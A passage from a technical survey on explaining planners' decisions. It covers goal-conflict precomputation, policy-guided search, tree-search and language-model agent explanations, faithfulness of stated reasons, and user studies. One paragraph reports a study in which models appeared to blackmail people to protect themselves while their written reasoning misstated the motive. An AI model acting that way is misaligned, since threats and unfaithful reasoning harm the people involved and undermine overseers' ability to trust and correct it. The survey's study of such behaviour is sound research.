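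Sreedharan and Bercher also rewrote their 100 explanation problems for a planner that handles uncertain outcomes, using artificial uncertainty to represent every possible shorter plan. The planner solved only 18 within 30 minutes, while the game-based version solved all 100. This is an extreme case, because almost every action in the model became a possible outcome at every step. A rover with a few known ways to fail would have far fewer outcomes to plan for.

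## Shortening the wait

A builder can shorten the wait by computing answers before anyone asks, showing results before the search has finished, reusing earlier work, or searching fewer plans. The later options generally take more effort to build or give less reliable answers, so it makes sense to try the four in roughly this order.

### Computing the answers beforehand

If the system finds all the goal conflicts before the session, it can then check whether a selection of goals is possible without running a planner. A selection is possible exactly when it contains no conflict, so the system only has to look through the list of conflicts.

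Schmalz, Groß and colleagues (2026) say in *Iterative Planning with MUGS Explanations* that this lookup takes a few seconds. Finding a new plan took 25 seconds on average in their experiments, and up to five minutes. Programmers who copy the condition printed in the paper will wrongly reject some selections, because it accepts a selection only if it is part, but not all, of some conflict. The family's only conflict is {cooking, match}, so the condition would reject shopping together with the match, although the family has time for both.

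A rough calculation shows how much the lookup can save. In the trial by Fouilhé and colleagues, people using the chat version had 15 minutes for the main task, and their questions turned into 41.7 formal queries on average. If each query had needed a new 25-second plan, the computing alone would have taken

$$41.7 \times 25 \text{ s} \approx 1{,}043 \text{ s} \approx 17.4 \text{ minutes},$$

which is longer than the whole session. At three seconds per lookup, the same queries take about two minutes and leave almost 13 for reading and thinking.

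This is only an illustration, because it combines the number of queries from one study with the planning time from another. People who had to wait 25 seconds each time would probably ask fewer questions. On the other hand, 25 seconds is the time for one planning run, and working out a conflict from scratch usually takes many.

Computing everything in advance lets the system work while nobody is waiting. It doesn't reduce the total work and may well increase it, since the system also prepares answers that nobody will ask for. Computing in advance suits a rover team whose requests arrive hours before the approval meeting, provided the computation finishes. With the largest budget in Eifler's tests, it finished within 30 minutes for only half of the tasks.

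Two choices can make the computation itself faster. Eifler's results suggest testing sets of goals directly when there are up to about 15 goals, and exploring the states exhaustively when there are more. For wishes that depend only on which actions the plan uses, simple flags are often faster than automata. When Eifler computed a compact description of all reachable states, using automata took up to ten times as long in most domains and up to a hundred times as long in one delivery domain.

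A lookup also doesn't produce a plan. Operators may not need one while they are choosing goals, but they eventually need a plan to approve, so the planner should start on it as soon as the selection looks settled.

### When stored answers expire

Stored answers are correct only for the task the system analysed. If the task changes, the system doesn't always have to throw all of them away:

| What changes | Answers that stay correct | What the system must compute again |
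|---|---|---|
| The operator removes a soft goal | All answers about the other goals | Nothing |
| The operator adds a soft goal | Answers about selections without it | Conflicts that include the new goal |
| The budget grows | "Possible" | "Impossible" |
| The budget shrinks | "Impossible" | "Possible" |
| The robot carries out part of a plan, as predicted | "Impossible" | "Possible" |
| Something unexpected happens, or someone corrects the model | None for certain | Everything |

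With a bigger budget, every old plan still works, so any combination of goals that was achievable remains achievable. As the robot carries out a plan, combinations can become unachievable, but no new ones become achievable. This is because anything it can still do from its current position is the rest of some plan it could have followed from the start. This reasoning fails if an activity uses less time or energy than the model predicted, as activities on the Mars rovers often did.

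When the operator adds a goal, the system can make it a hard goal and look for conflicts among the old soft goals. Each set it finds forms a new conflict when combined with the new goal, unless the set was already a conflict by itself. This halves the number of subsets to consider, compared with starting again with all the goals. The operator may still have to wait for answers about the new goal, but the system can keep answering questions about the others in the meantime.

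### Working ahead on likely questions

When a complete list of conflicts would take too long to compute, the system can prepare answers to the operator's most likely next questions while the operator reads the plan. In Eifler's user study, people often requested a few plans before asking their first question, though in the family task those who had used the tool before tended to skip this stage.

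When the chosen goals had no plan, participants in the same study asked at least one question in 57% to 71% of cases, depending on the domain, compared with 51% to 53% when there was a plan. A system could therefore start looking for the conflict as soon as the planner fails, without waiting for the operator to ask why.

Suggested questions are also easy to prepare for, because the system chooses them itself. Users of the chat version picked them more often than they typed their own. A system could compute the answers to its one to three suggestions before showing the buttons. Fouilhé and colleagues had already stored every answer, so their trial doesn't show how much waiting this would save. Preparing the answer to a broad suggestion such as "Can I enforce any other goals?" would also take a lot of computation, because it turns into many queries.

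Questions about actions are harder to predict, but the most common type in Krarup and colleagues' collection, "Why is A in the plan?", has only one version for each action. For a plan with 12 actions, the system could remove each action in turn and plan again. With a three-minute limit per action, this would take at most 36 minutes on one processor, or nine minutes on four.

Answering predicted questions in advance wastes computation, since the operator may never ask most of them. The system should pause this work whenever a real question arrives, because it could otherwise delay the answer.

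### Answering before the search has finished

Many planners find a first plan quickly and then keep improving it. As soon as that first plan passes the check against the original model, the system can show it to the operator, marked as provisional. If the alternative takes 55 minutes and the original plan takes 40, the message should say that the best alternative so far is 15 minutes slower. The operator can then let the search continue, or stop it if even a much better alternative would be too slow.

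A search for conflicts can stop early too. The exhaustive algorithm records each goal combination for which it has found a plan, so every entry is correct, but the record may be incomplete when the search stops. Suppose the search stops after finding a plan for shopping and the match, but before finding any plan that includes cooking. The system would derive the conflict {cooking} and tell the parent that cooking is impossible, when the parent could cook by giving up the match.

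The interface therefore needs three different answers:

- "Possible" means that the system has found a plan and can show it.
- "Impossible" means that the system has ruled out every plan.
- "None found yet" covers everything else, and should come with the time spent searching and a button to continue.

The system could also stop early and return the conflicts it has proved so far. Eifler points to MARCO, an algorithm from constraint solving that can produce some conflicts when finding all of them would take too long. Stopping early leads to the opposite kind of error. Every conflict on the list is real, but a selection that avoids them all may still be impossible because of one the system hasn't found.

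A builder with enough computing power could keep both records. The system would then classify a selection as possible if it fits inside a combination already reached, impossible if it contains a proved conflict, and undecided otherwise. As both searches continue, fewer selections remain undecided, and the system never has to withdraw an answer of "possible" or "impossible".

Operators can also get early answers when they ask how much more energy or time would resolve a conflict. Eifler's algorithms start with the tightest limits and work towards looser ones. If one extra unit of energy is enough, the operator can be told while the algorithms continue with two, three and four extra units. In Eifler's tests with limited resources, computing the conflicts for five successively looser limits was generally feasible.

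### Reusing the search or the plan

When the operator loosens a limit, much of the earlier search still applies. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann reported in 2022 that their two methods for reusing it could in theory be exponentially better than starting again, and that experiments confirmed the advantage. A larger comparison in Eifler's thesis, covering 4,580 tasks, is less encouraging. Each task has a series of successively looser limits and counts as solved if the algorithm found the conflicts for the whole series.

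| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Start afresh for each limit | 2,939 |
| Continue from the points where the search stopped | 2,695 |
| Carry over the goal combinations already reached | 2,452 |

Carrying over combinations lets the search discard more states, but only if it also estimates which goals are still reachable from each state, which takes time. With these estimates, Eifler's search solved 2,452 tasks when it carried over combinations and 2,103 when it started afresh. Starting afresh without the estimates was still better overall.

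Continuing an old search takes a lot of memory, because the system has to store every state at which the search stopped. Without the estimates, this method solved only 1,997 tasks and ran out of memory on all the others.

Reuse did better than starting afresh in four of the seven domains. Continuing the search worked especially well for family afternoons, where it solved 788 of 1,125 tasks, compared with 584 when starting afresh. Slightly extending a shop's opening hours adds few new situations, so the search has little left to explore. But starting afresh did better in the other two domains with time windows, so it makes sense for a team to test both approaches on its own tasks before building reuse into the system.

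The system can also repair the existing plan by replanning only part of it. The encoding for replacing an action already works this way, since it leaves everything before the operator's action unchanged. In Krarup and colleagues' timing test, questions of this kind added the least planning time but worsened the plans most.

A repair can fail when a new plan would succeed, as it did when the warehouse operator wanted Tom to load p2 without changing any earlier action. A failed repair should therefore trigger a full search, and the operator should see "no repair found" until that search finishes.

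Repair is probably most useful close to the deadline, because the people approving the plan have already checked the parts that stay the same. The MAPGEN staff preferred to build their plans a few observations at a time for a similar reason.

### Searching near a learned policy

In large tasks, even a long search may cover only a small part of what is possible, so it matters which part it covers. Eifler, Fišer and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Oversubscription Planning with Goal-Conflict Explanations*, use a learned policy to choose that part. The policy is a neural network that takes a state and gives each possible action a probability. They trained one policy for each domain, for up to eight hours, and reused it for every task in that domain.

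Following the policy's most probable action at every step produces at most one plan, which gives little information about conflicts. The method therefore also considers plans within a chosen distance, the *radius*, of the policy. Let $\pi = \langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle$ be a plan that passes through the states $s_0, \dots, s_n$, and let $P(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the policy gives action $a$ in state $s$. Eifler and colleagues measure the distance in two ways.

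The *action-probability distance* looks at how far each chosen action falls short of the favourite, and takes the largest gap:

$$\delta_P(\pi) = \max_i \Big( \max_a P(a \mid s_{i-1}) - P(a_i \mid s_{i-1}) \Big).$$

The *diverging-actions distance* $\delta_\#(\pi)$ counts the steps at which the plan doesn't take the favourite.

Suppose the policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With a probability radius of 0.1, the search can take either of the first two actions but not the third. It can also depart from the policy's most probable action at every later step, as long as the action it takes is at most 0.1 less probable. With a radius of one diverging action, the search can take any of the three, but if it takes the second or third, it has to follow the policy at every other step.

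Neither distance can shrink as a plan gets longer, so the search can abandon a partial plan as soon as its distance exceeds the radius.

Every plan inside the radius is valid, so any combination of goals that the search reaches is possible. But the search doesn't cover plans outside the radius, so it may report a false conflict, and the operator may give up a goal unnecessarily. The same is true of a search that stops early.

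A reported conflict isn't always part of a real one, although the paper claims it is. If the policy never goes shopping, the method might report {shopping} as a conflict, although the family's only real conflict is {cooking, match}. Every real conflict does contain a reported one, because a set of goals that no plan can reach can't be reached inside the radius either.

An example from the paper shows how the answers improve. It has four goals, here called A to D, and each complete plan reaches {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} or {C, D}. The goals have 16 subsets, including the empty one.

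| Plans considered | Pairs reached | Conflicts reported | Subsets found reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the policy's favourite actions | {B, C} | {A}, {D} | 4 |
| Probability radius of 0.1 | {A, B}, {B, C} | {A, C}, {D} | 6 |
| One diverging action | {A, C}, {B, C}, {C, D} | {A, B}, {A, D}, {B, D} | 8 |
| All plans | All four | {A, B, C}, {A, D}, {B, D} | 9 |

With the policy alone, the search finds only {B, C}, {B}, {C} and the empty set, so the system would tell an operator who asked for A that it was impossible. With one diverging action, the only remaining mistake is that the system reports that A and B exclude each other, when the operator can have both by giving up C.

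Eifler and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of subsets found reachable, so the best possible score here is 9/16, not 1. Their printed formula counts only proper subsets of a conflict, the same error as in the lookup condition. For the exact search, it would give a count of 8 instead of 9, because {C, D} isn't part of any conflict.

They tested the method on 11 standard test domains and on Beluga, which models part of a logistics problem at Airbus. Workers unload aircraft parts from a Beluga transport plane and move them through a system of storage racks to the factory, where they have to arrive in a certain order. The largest Beluga tasks are of realistic size, and finding their exact conflicts isn't feasible.

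The policy helped the search find a single plan within two minutes. Compared with LAMA, a well-known satisficing planner, the search solved 8% more tasks on average with the probability radius and 15% more with diverging actions. The gains were large in three domains and smaller in three others, including Beluga, while LAMA did better on elevator tasks. Some of the test tasks had also been used to train the policies, which may have inflated the results. These made up 84% of the test tasks in one of the domains with smaller gains but none in Beluga, so the improvement in Beluga is more convincing.

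The policy might also speed up answers to questions about alternative plans, which usually have a fixed set of goals and no budget. In a preliminary test on 917 such tasks, with 30 minutes for each, the two versions solved 36 and 65 more than a standard search.

For conflicts, Eifler and colleagues compared the method with an ordinary exhaustive search that stopped when time ran out. On tasks small enough to have known exact answers, the ordinary search approached those answers faster in nine of the 12 domains. The policy did guide the search usefully, since with diverging actions it needed fewer states to reach the same accuracy in every domain. But on small tasks, the time spent consulting a neural network at each state presumably cancels out that advantage.

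The policy was more useful on tasks too large for the exact method. Eifler and colleagues could make a meaningful comparison in eight domains. With a budget of three quarters of the best known cost of reaching all the goals, at least one version of the policy-based method beat the ordinary search in seven of them. In four, the diverging-actions version found more than twice as large a share of the subsets reachable after 30 minutes as the ordinary search did. With a budget of half that cost, there was no clear difference.

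Beluga wasn't among those eight domains. In the four left out, either the methods solved no large tasks in common or all of them found too few reachable combinations to compare. The test therefore gives some evidence that a policy helps to find plans for the Airbus problem, but no evidence that it finds useful conflicts in that problem's largest tasks.

A builder should try the ordinary time-limited search first, since it needs no training, and add a policy if that search finds too little. Counting diverging actions is the safer way to measure distance. The probability-based measure depends on how concentrated the policy's probabilities are, and in the block-stacking domain the policy's most probable action almost always had a probability above 0.9. Small radii therefore added nothing, and alternatives became available only at a radius of 1, which allows every plan.

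The system can widen the search radius while time remains, instead of fixing it in advance. It saves the states just outside the current radius, finishes searching inside it, and then continues from the saved states. If the system reports that it found no plan that achieves both goals among those it considered, the operator can also decide whether to wait for a wider search.

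## Questioning planners that have no explicit model

When an operator asks why Tom doesn't load p2, the system can add that action to the planning task because a model describes what loading requires and what it changes. Many planners have no such description to edit. A learned policy is a neural network, and nobody can identify which part of it contains the goals. A tree search tries actions in a simulator, a program that computes what happens next but that the operator may be unable to read. A language-model agent plans and carries out a task using tools such as a web browser, and may have little more than the user's request to work from.

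A system can still answer questions about planners that have no explicit model. It can simulate the alternative the operator asks about, look it up in the search records, or have the language model generate an explanation, which is the quickest method but the least reliable.

### Simulating the alternative

The simplest way to answer "why not B?" with a policy and a simulator is to return the simulator to the moment of the choice, force B, and let the policy continue from there. The result shows what this policy would do after B, which may be far from the best possible continuation. If the policy rarely took B during training, it may handle the resulting situations badly and make B look worse than it is.

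Simulation can also help to find the cause of a decision. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, present a method called CEMA, which needs only a program that can simulate how a situation might develop. In their main example, another car cuts in front of a self-driving car and slows down, and the self-driving car changes lanes. A passenger asks why. CEMA works out the answer in four steps:

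1. It goes back to a moment before the lane change.
2. It simulates 100 ways the traffic could have developed from there, with the other car taking different routes, and notes in which of them the self-driving car changes lanes.
3. To find the purpose of the lane change, it compares the average results with and without it. For each result $r$, such as travel time or collisions, it computes $\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{change}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{no change}]$. The largest difference is in travel time.
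4. To find the outside cause, it fits a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from what the other car does. Slowing down turns out to be a strong predictor.

The passenger learns that changing lanes shortens the trip. After asking a second question, the passenger learns that the other car is slower and decelerating. The passenger can also ask about a foil (an alternative action), such as going straight.

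In four driving scenarios, the causes CEMA found agreed with explanations written by the driving system's developers. They still agreed when the researchers added more vehicles, up to 20 in one scenario, and CEMA could find them with far fewer than 100 simulations. But it can only find causes that the simulator produces and that appear on a list of features prepared by the developers, such as "slower than us". The researchers also had to translate every question into a formal query by hand.

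AXIS, a later system described in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), lets a language model choose which simulations to run. The model has four commands, which let it add a vehicle, remove one, make one behave differently, or look up what a vehicle was doing at a certain time. After each simulation, the model drafts an explanation, then either runs another simulation or stops. Most of the models tested stopped after about five of the ten rounds allowed.

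The researchers tested five language models on ten driving scenarios, and a sixth model graded the explanations against an expert's. AXIS raised every model's average correctness grade by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale. These gains are probably too high, because the researchers reported the AXIS round with the best combined grades for correctness and user preference, while the same models without a simulator got only one attempt. An operator has no expert answer to use in picking the best round.

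They also tested whether the explanations helped the grading model predict a vehicle's goal and next action, but didn't use those scores to pick rounds. Goal predictions improved for four of the five models and stayed the same for the other. Next-action predictions improved for two and got worse for three. Simulations seem to help a language model explain where a vehicle is heading, but the evidence that they help it explain the vehicle's next move is weak.

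### How many runs an answer takes

A hundred simulations may be enough to find a strong cause, but comparing two success rates takes more. Suppose a delivery policy succeeds in about 70% of runs, and the operator wants to know the rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The number of independent runs needed is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.05^2} \approx 323.$$

The foil needs about as many runs, for a total of 646. If each takes two seconds, the operator waits over 21 minutes with one processor, or about 40 seconds with 32.

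Even then, the difference between the two rates is only accurate to within about 7 points, because both estimates contain errors. If the original succeeds in 70% of runs and the foil in 65%, the operator can't tell which is better. Estimating the difference to within 5 points takes about 646 runs of each, or nearly 1,300 in all. Halving that margin would take four times as many.

The system can use fewer runs by testing the original and the foil against the same random events, such as the same traffic and breakdowns. Suppose the original succeeds 70% of the time and the foil 60%, and in 86% of these paired runs both succeed or both fail. About 200 pairs, or 400 runs, are then enough to measure the difference to within 5 percentage points. With separate random events, it would take almost 1,400 runs.

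### Reading the search tree

Some planners have already simulated many alternatives before an operator asks a question. *Monte Carlo tree search* starts from the current state, tries an action, simulates what might follow and records how well it went. It repeats this many times, returning more often to actions that have done well. This builds a tree of possible futures, with the number of visits and the average value recorded at each branch. The planner uses these numbers to choose its action, so an answer that reports them correctly gives the actual basis for the choice.

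An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, built such a system for dispatchers who assign passengers to shared vehicles. A dispatcher fills in a template, such as "Is it expected that passenger 1 will be dropped off too late?" The system turns it into a formula:

$$AG\,(t_{\text{est}} \le t_d + t_a).$$

Here $t_{\text{est}}$ is the estimated drop-off time, $t_d$ the requested time and $t_a$ the delay allowed. $A$ means "in every future" and $G$ means "at every point". The system checks the formula throughout the tree and records each violation and its size. In one example, the search had simulated about 150 futures. The passenger was late in about 10% of them, by 19 to 27 minutes, mainly because the vehicle had about four other stops to make first.

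If the dispatcher asks why a different vehicle didn't get the job, the system first checks whether that choice would break a firm rule, such as the vehicle's capacity limit. If it wouldn't, the system compares the two choices' scores. In another example, the recommended vehicle scored 192 and the alternative 35.

The tree may contain very little about the alternative, because the search mostly explores promising actions. The dispatcher can then ask for more detail, and the system continues the search from that branch. In one case it examined 74 new futures and found that the passenger would arrive too early in 84% of them, by about 33 minutes. Continuing from the branch takes much less computation than searching again from the start. In a survey of 82 people, the written answers got better ratings than a map or a picture of the tree.

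Dispatchers can't rely on the 10% as the chance of a late arrival, because the search samples futures unevenly, returning more often to actions that have done well, and futures that share a branch aren't independent. To estimate that chance, the system would have to fix the decision and run separate simulations. Even if a formula holds everywhere in the tree, it may fail in futures the search never visited.

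Templates limit what dispatchers can ask. In *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, An, Wang and colleagues (2025) let dispatchers type freely and had a language model match each message to one of 26 question types and write the formula. They tried 620 questions, three times each, and automatically scored the answers for agreement with the facts in a reference answer. On the first attempt, GPT-4o alone scored 42%, and the version with logic checks scored 72%.

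Somebody also has to write the question types and formulas for each new application. In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) skip the formulas and give the language model the tree's statistics directly. They tested this with 21 questions about a small game in which a character must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. The model identified the right state in 20 questions but the right action in only 15. It included all the evidence it should have in 15 answers.

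An answer can mention the evidence and still get it wrong. In the paper's printed example, the user asks why the character went left. The answer says that moving down was too risky, but puts that risk at 34.1% in one place and 78.4% in another. The risk of going left was 58.4%, so by the first figure moving down was safer. Lu and colleagues point out that the answer skips one of the possible moves, but they don't mention the contradiction. This is another reason to have ordinary code insert the numbers.

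### How well language models plan now

Frontier language models can now solve many planning tasks, although for years studies found that language models couldn't reliably solve even simple ones. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, updated 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave several models 360 new PDDL tasks, 45 from each of eight domains. The models had no tools, and the researchers checked every plan with VAL. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the best conventional planner they tested, Scorpion Maidu, which had half an hour per task.

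The researchers also replaced every meaningful name with random letters to see whether the models relied on familiar words. Renaming makes no difference to a conventional planner.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Miconic (elevators) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
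| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| All eight domains | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the best scores are probably higher now. The results vary widely by domain, and a team planning for rovers would have done much better with the conventional planner. Conventional planners also need far less computing power, often solving a task in seconds on a single processor core, and they are clearly better when the plan has to be optimal. Corrêa and colleagues didn't test tasks with timing or numeric quantities.

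If a formal task exists, an operator can question a language model in the same way as any other planner. But a language model can't prove that no plan exists, so when it fails to find one, the system should report "none found yet".

### Plans that users can edit

Most people who use a language-model agent don't have a formal task. They ask it to book a shuttle or summarise some papers, and its plan is a list of steps in ordinary language that VAL can't check. Several systems instead show users the plan and let them change it.

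*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal et al., 2025) describes an open-source system from Microsoft in which the agent can't start until the user accepts its plan. The user can edit the steps directly, describe a change in a message or ask for a new plan. For example, if the agent plans to look on Amazon for a Surface laptop charger, a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official one can change that step. The user's alternative is a foil, but the user has to supply the reason for it.

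Once the agent starts, the user can pause it, take over the browser or adjust later steps. If the agent replans, the user must approve the new plan. Some actions, such as uploading a file, always need the user's approval, while others, such as scrolling, never do. A language model determines whether actions in between, such as clicking a button, need approval.

The user can also ask questions when the task is finished. Magentic-UI answers immediately if the agent doesn't have to take any further action. Otherwise, it starts a new round of planning that takes the earlier task into account. Since tasks can take from a few minutes to several hours, changing a step beforehand wastes much less time than discovering a misunderstanding at the end.

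People often can't tell whether a plan is good until they have seen some results. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu et al., 2024) therefore lets researchers switch between planning and execution. It offers a few plans for exploring a research question, and the user picks one and assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. After a step has run, the user can correct its output, for example by removing irrelevant papers, or rewrite the step and run it again. If a change makes the later steps pointless, Cocoa replaces them. In a lab study, 16 researchers found Cocoa easier to steer than a chat version of the same agent.

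Editing gives the user control but doesn't show the consequences of an edit. The operator in the warehouse could compare 20 time units with 23.5, but someone who changes "Amazon" to "Microsoft" won't know the difference in price or delivery time until the agent has visited both sites. The agent could estimate the difference, but without a simulator or a search, the estimate would be a guess.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

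The user can ask the agent why it chose Amazon, and it will nearly always give a sensible answer. An explanation is *plausible* if it sounds reasonable and *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its decision. A language model can produce a plausible reason for a choice even if that reason did not influence the choice.

The best evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). The study tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps another model predict what the first will do when the situation changes. Explanations helped for every model tested, so they contain information about how a model decides. But even those from the best models corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. In one example, a model explained a decision about whether to swerve around pedestrians, then did the opposite of what its explanation implied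 when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

A model's stated reasons can also vary when nothing relevant has changed. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that a change in wording can alter a model's description of its own state, such as its uncertainty, even when that state hasn't changed in any way that affects its work. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reports that a model can give different answers and explanations when it gets the same input twice. An operator who asks only once may therefore get one of several reasons the model could have given.

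Reading the model's reasoning from before the decision doesn't fully solve the problem. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes tests in which models appeared to blackmail people to protect themselves. It regenerated the reasoning many times from chosen points to see which sentences affected the outcome. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on the decision, although a reader would naturally take them for the motive.

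Written reasoning can still affect what an agent does, even if it doesn't correctly explain why. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents navigating simple grids. When the researchers transplanted the first part of the reasoning from one decision into another and then made the agent act, its action followed the transplanted text. But changes in the agent's reported beliefs didn't consistently explain changes in its preferred action.

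### Rerunning the agent to test a reason

A stated reason is best treated as a hypothesis. Suppose the agent says it chose Amazon because the charger was cheaper there. The system can test this as follows:

1. Save the web pages the agent saw, and block real purchases.
2. Run the agent again about ten times from just before the choice, without changing anything. This shows how much its choice varies by chance.
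3. Make the two prices equal, keep all other wording the same, and run it ten more times.
4. Compare how often it chooses Amazon.

| Chooses Amazon at the original prices | Chooses Amazon at equal prices | What the user can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | The price matters a great deal |
| 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | The price probably wasn't the main reason |
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | The choice varies by chance, and the price has no obvious effect |

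Ten runs of each version are enough to detect a large effect. If the price made no difference, a result as lopsided as the one in the first row would occur only about once in 900 tests. Detecting smaller effects takes hundreds of runs, as it does for policies.

Providers of language models charge for this by the *token*, a piece of a word that the model reads or writes. Stating a reason may take 300 tokens, or three seconds for a model that writes 100 tokens a second. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used all 65,536 of its allowed reasoning tokens on one task, which would take nearly 11 minutes at the same speed. Twenty runs of that length use about 1.3 million tokens, and 646 runs use about 42 million. The runs can happen in parallel, so the total charge grows faster than the waiting time.

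Restarting the agent just before the choice avoids most of that computation, but it keeps everything the agent had already written. If the agent had settled on Amazon earlier, changing the price at this point may have no effect, even though the price originally persuaded it. When the first test finds no effect, the system should therefore try again from an earlier point before it rejects the stated reason.

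For everyday questions, a builder can show the stated reason immediately, label it "the agent's own account, not tested", and offer the rerun as a button. For purchases, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo, the system should do the rerun before the user approves the action.

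## What trials with people show

A fast, correct answer is only useful if it helps someone choose a better plan or reject a bad one. Some trials measured this fairly directly, while others measured how satisfied people said they were, which is easier but less useful to a designer.

### Satisfaction with a plan comparison

Krarup and colleagues gave 20 volunteers the warehouse plan and asked them to imagine that they worked there. Most were students, engineers, software developers or researchers. All 20 could ask the system's seven kinds of question. For ten of them, the system marked the differences between the original and alternative plans in colour and highlighted the costs. The other ten saw the two plans side by side with no marking. Volunteers in both groups continued until they felt they understood the plan or no longer found the system useful.

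The group with the marked comparison asked 5.1 questions on average and spent 24.2 minutes, compared with 3.7 questions and 21.1 minutes for the other group. On a five-point scale of satisfaction with the explanations, the median rating was 4 ("somewhat agree") with the marking and 3 ("neutral") without it.

The published test makes this difference look more certain than it is. It gives a t-value of 5.57 and a p-value of about one in ten million. Those two numbers fit a test on about 160 ratings, or eight per person, that treats each rating as if it came from a different person. But someone who likes the system will probably agree with most of the statements about it. If each person gives $m$ ratings that correlate with strength $\rho$, the t-value should shrink to

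$$t' = \frac{t}{\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}}.$$

If each person's eight ratings have a correlation of 0.5, the t-statistic falls to about 2.6, which for 20 people gives a p-value of about 0.02. If the ratings were perfectly correlated, it would fall to about 2.0, which isn't significant. The volunteers probably preferred the marked display, but the evidence is modest.

Nobody tested whether the volunteers understood the plan, and the research on over-reliance showed that satisfaction is a poor measure of understanding. Because both groups could ask questions, the trial compares two displays and can't show whether asking helps. The volunteers' comments are still useful to a designer. Several wanted reasons as well as a second plan, and one expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else".

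*A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (2024) tested contrastive questions in a controlled study of 128 people, using plans for running a home's appliances and energy supply. People who could ask the questions were more satisfied.

### Scores with and without questions

Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, tested how well people chose which goals to pursue. They gave every goal a number of points and asked people to find the achievable combination with the highest total. The planner and the program that computed the explanations had no access to the points. Participants earned £5, plus up to £2.50 depending on their score.

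One group could ask why a plan missed a goal or why no plan existed, and received the relevant goal conflicts in reply. The other could only select goals and request plans. Each of the three tasks had 50 people per group, and participants had up to 30 minutes. The last three columns give the p-values for the difference in average score between the groups at three moments.

| Task | Goals | Conflicts | 9 minutes | 18 minutes | 30 minutes |
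|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering packages | 15 | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A family's afternoon | 13 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mars rover | 14 | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

In the family task, people who could ask questions scored significantly higher throughout. In the delivery task, the two groups progressed at a similar pace at first, and the difference became significant from 15 minutes on. In the rover task, the group that could ask questions was ahead early, but the other group nearly caught up. These results are good evidence that conflict answers can help people choose goals, though the benefit depends on the task.

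The way Eifler and colleagues excluded participants may have exaggerated the benefit. They removed anyone in the question group who never asked a question, which was a quarter of the first-time users, but couldn't apply the same rule to the other group. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, an earlier report by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues with 20 people per group for each task, gives full counts of the exclusions. The researchers removed 11 of the 50 people who joined the question group and 2 of the 36 who joined the other.

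Suppose a quarter of the people in each group make little effort and score 50% of the maximum, while everyone else scores 80%. Both groups then average 72.5%. Excluding the low-effort people from the question group alone raises its average to 80%, even if the questions made no difference. Nobody who returned for a second task was excluded, but those people had already passed the filter, so the selection carries over. The filter probably doesn't explain the whole result, because it also applied to the rover task, where no lasting difference appeared.

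Eifler and colleagues attribute the weak rover result to inexperience. Among people who could ask questions, those who had used the tool before scored higher by the end than newcomers. However, the researchers had invited back people who made progress the first time, so the returning users may have been better at such tasks anyway. Among returning users alone, the advantage of being able to ask questions looks larger, but it wasn't significant at any of the three moments.

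The points make the trial measurable but less realistic, because the method is meant for operators who don't yet know how much each goal is worth. The trial therefore tests whether people understand which goals exclude each other, but provides little evidence on whether asking questions helps them work out what they want.

Participants also never saw a plan, only a list of the goals each plan reached, so the trial can't show whether questions help an operator notice a bad action or a missing fact. Participants who couldn't ask questions would have liked that kind of help. In the earlier report, 13 of them wanted to know what the model allowed, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect, while seven wanted to know which goals conflicted.

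Three people misread the conflicts and were unsure whether achieving one goal in a conflict ruled out one of the others or all of them. Giving up one goal is enough to resolve the conflict, but the report itself says that achieving one rules out all the others. A tool should therefore state in its answer that giving up one goal is enough.

### Removing the plans or drawing the conflicts

Schmalz and colleagues tested two changes to this tool, with 30 people in each of three groups. One group used it much as before. Another saw the conflicts as a chart, with a row for each goal, a column for each conflict and dots showing which goals each conflict contained. Bars and shading marked the goals and pairs of goals involved in the most conflicts. For the last group, the tool only looked up whether the selected goals were possible together, instead of running the planner.

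Every participant watched a video, passed a comprehension check and worked on a small practice task. They then did all three main tasks in one sitting, with 20 minutes for each. Having everyone do all three tasks is a better way to study experienced users than inviting back only the people who did well. But everyone did the tasks in the same order, so any effects of practice or tiredness can't be separated from differences between the tasks.

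Neither change gave a consistent advantage. The group with the chart found the answers to "Why is this goal not satisfied?" more helpful, but didn't score significantly higher.

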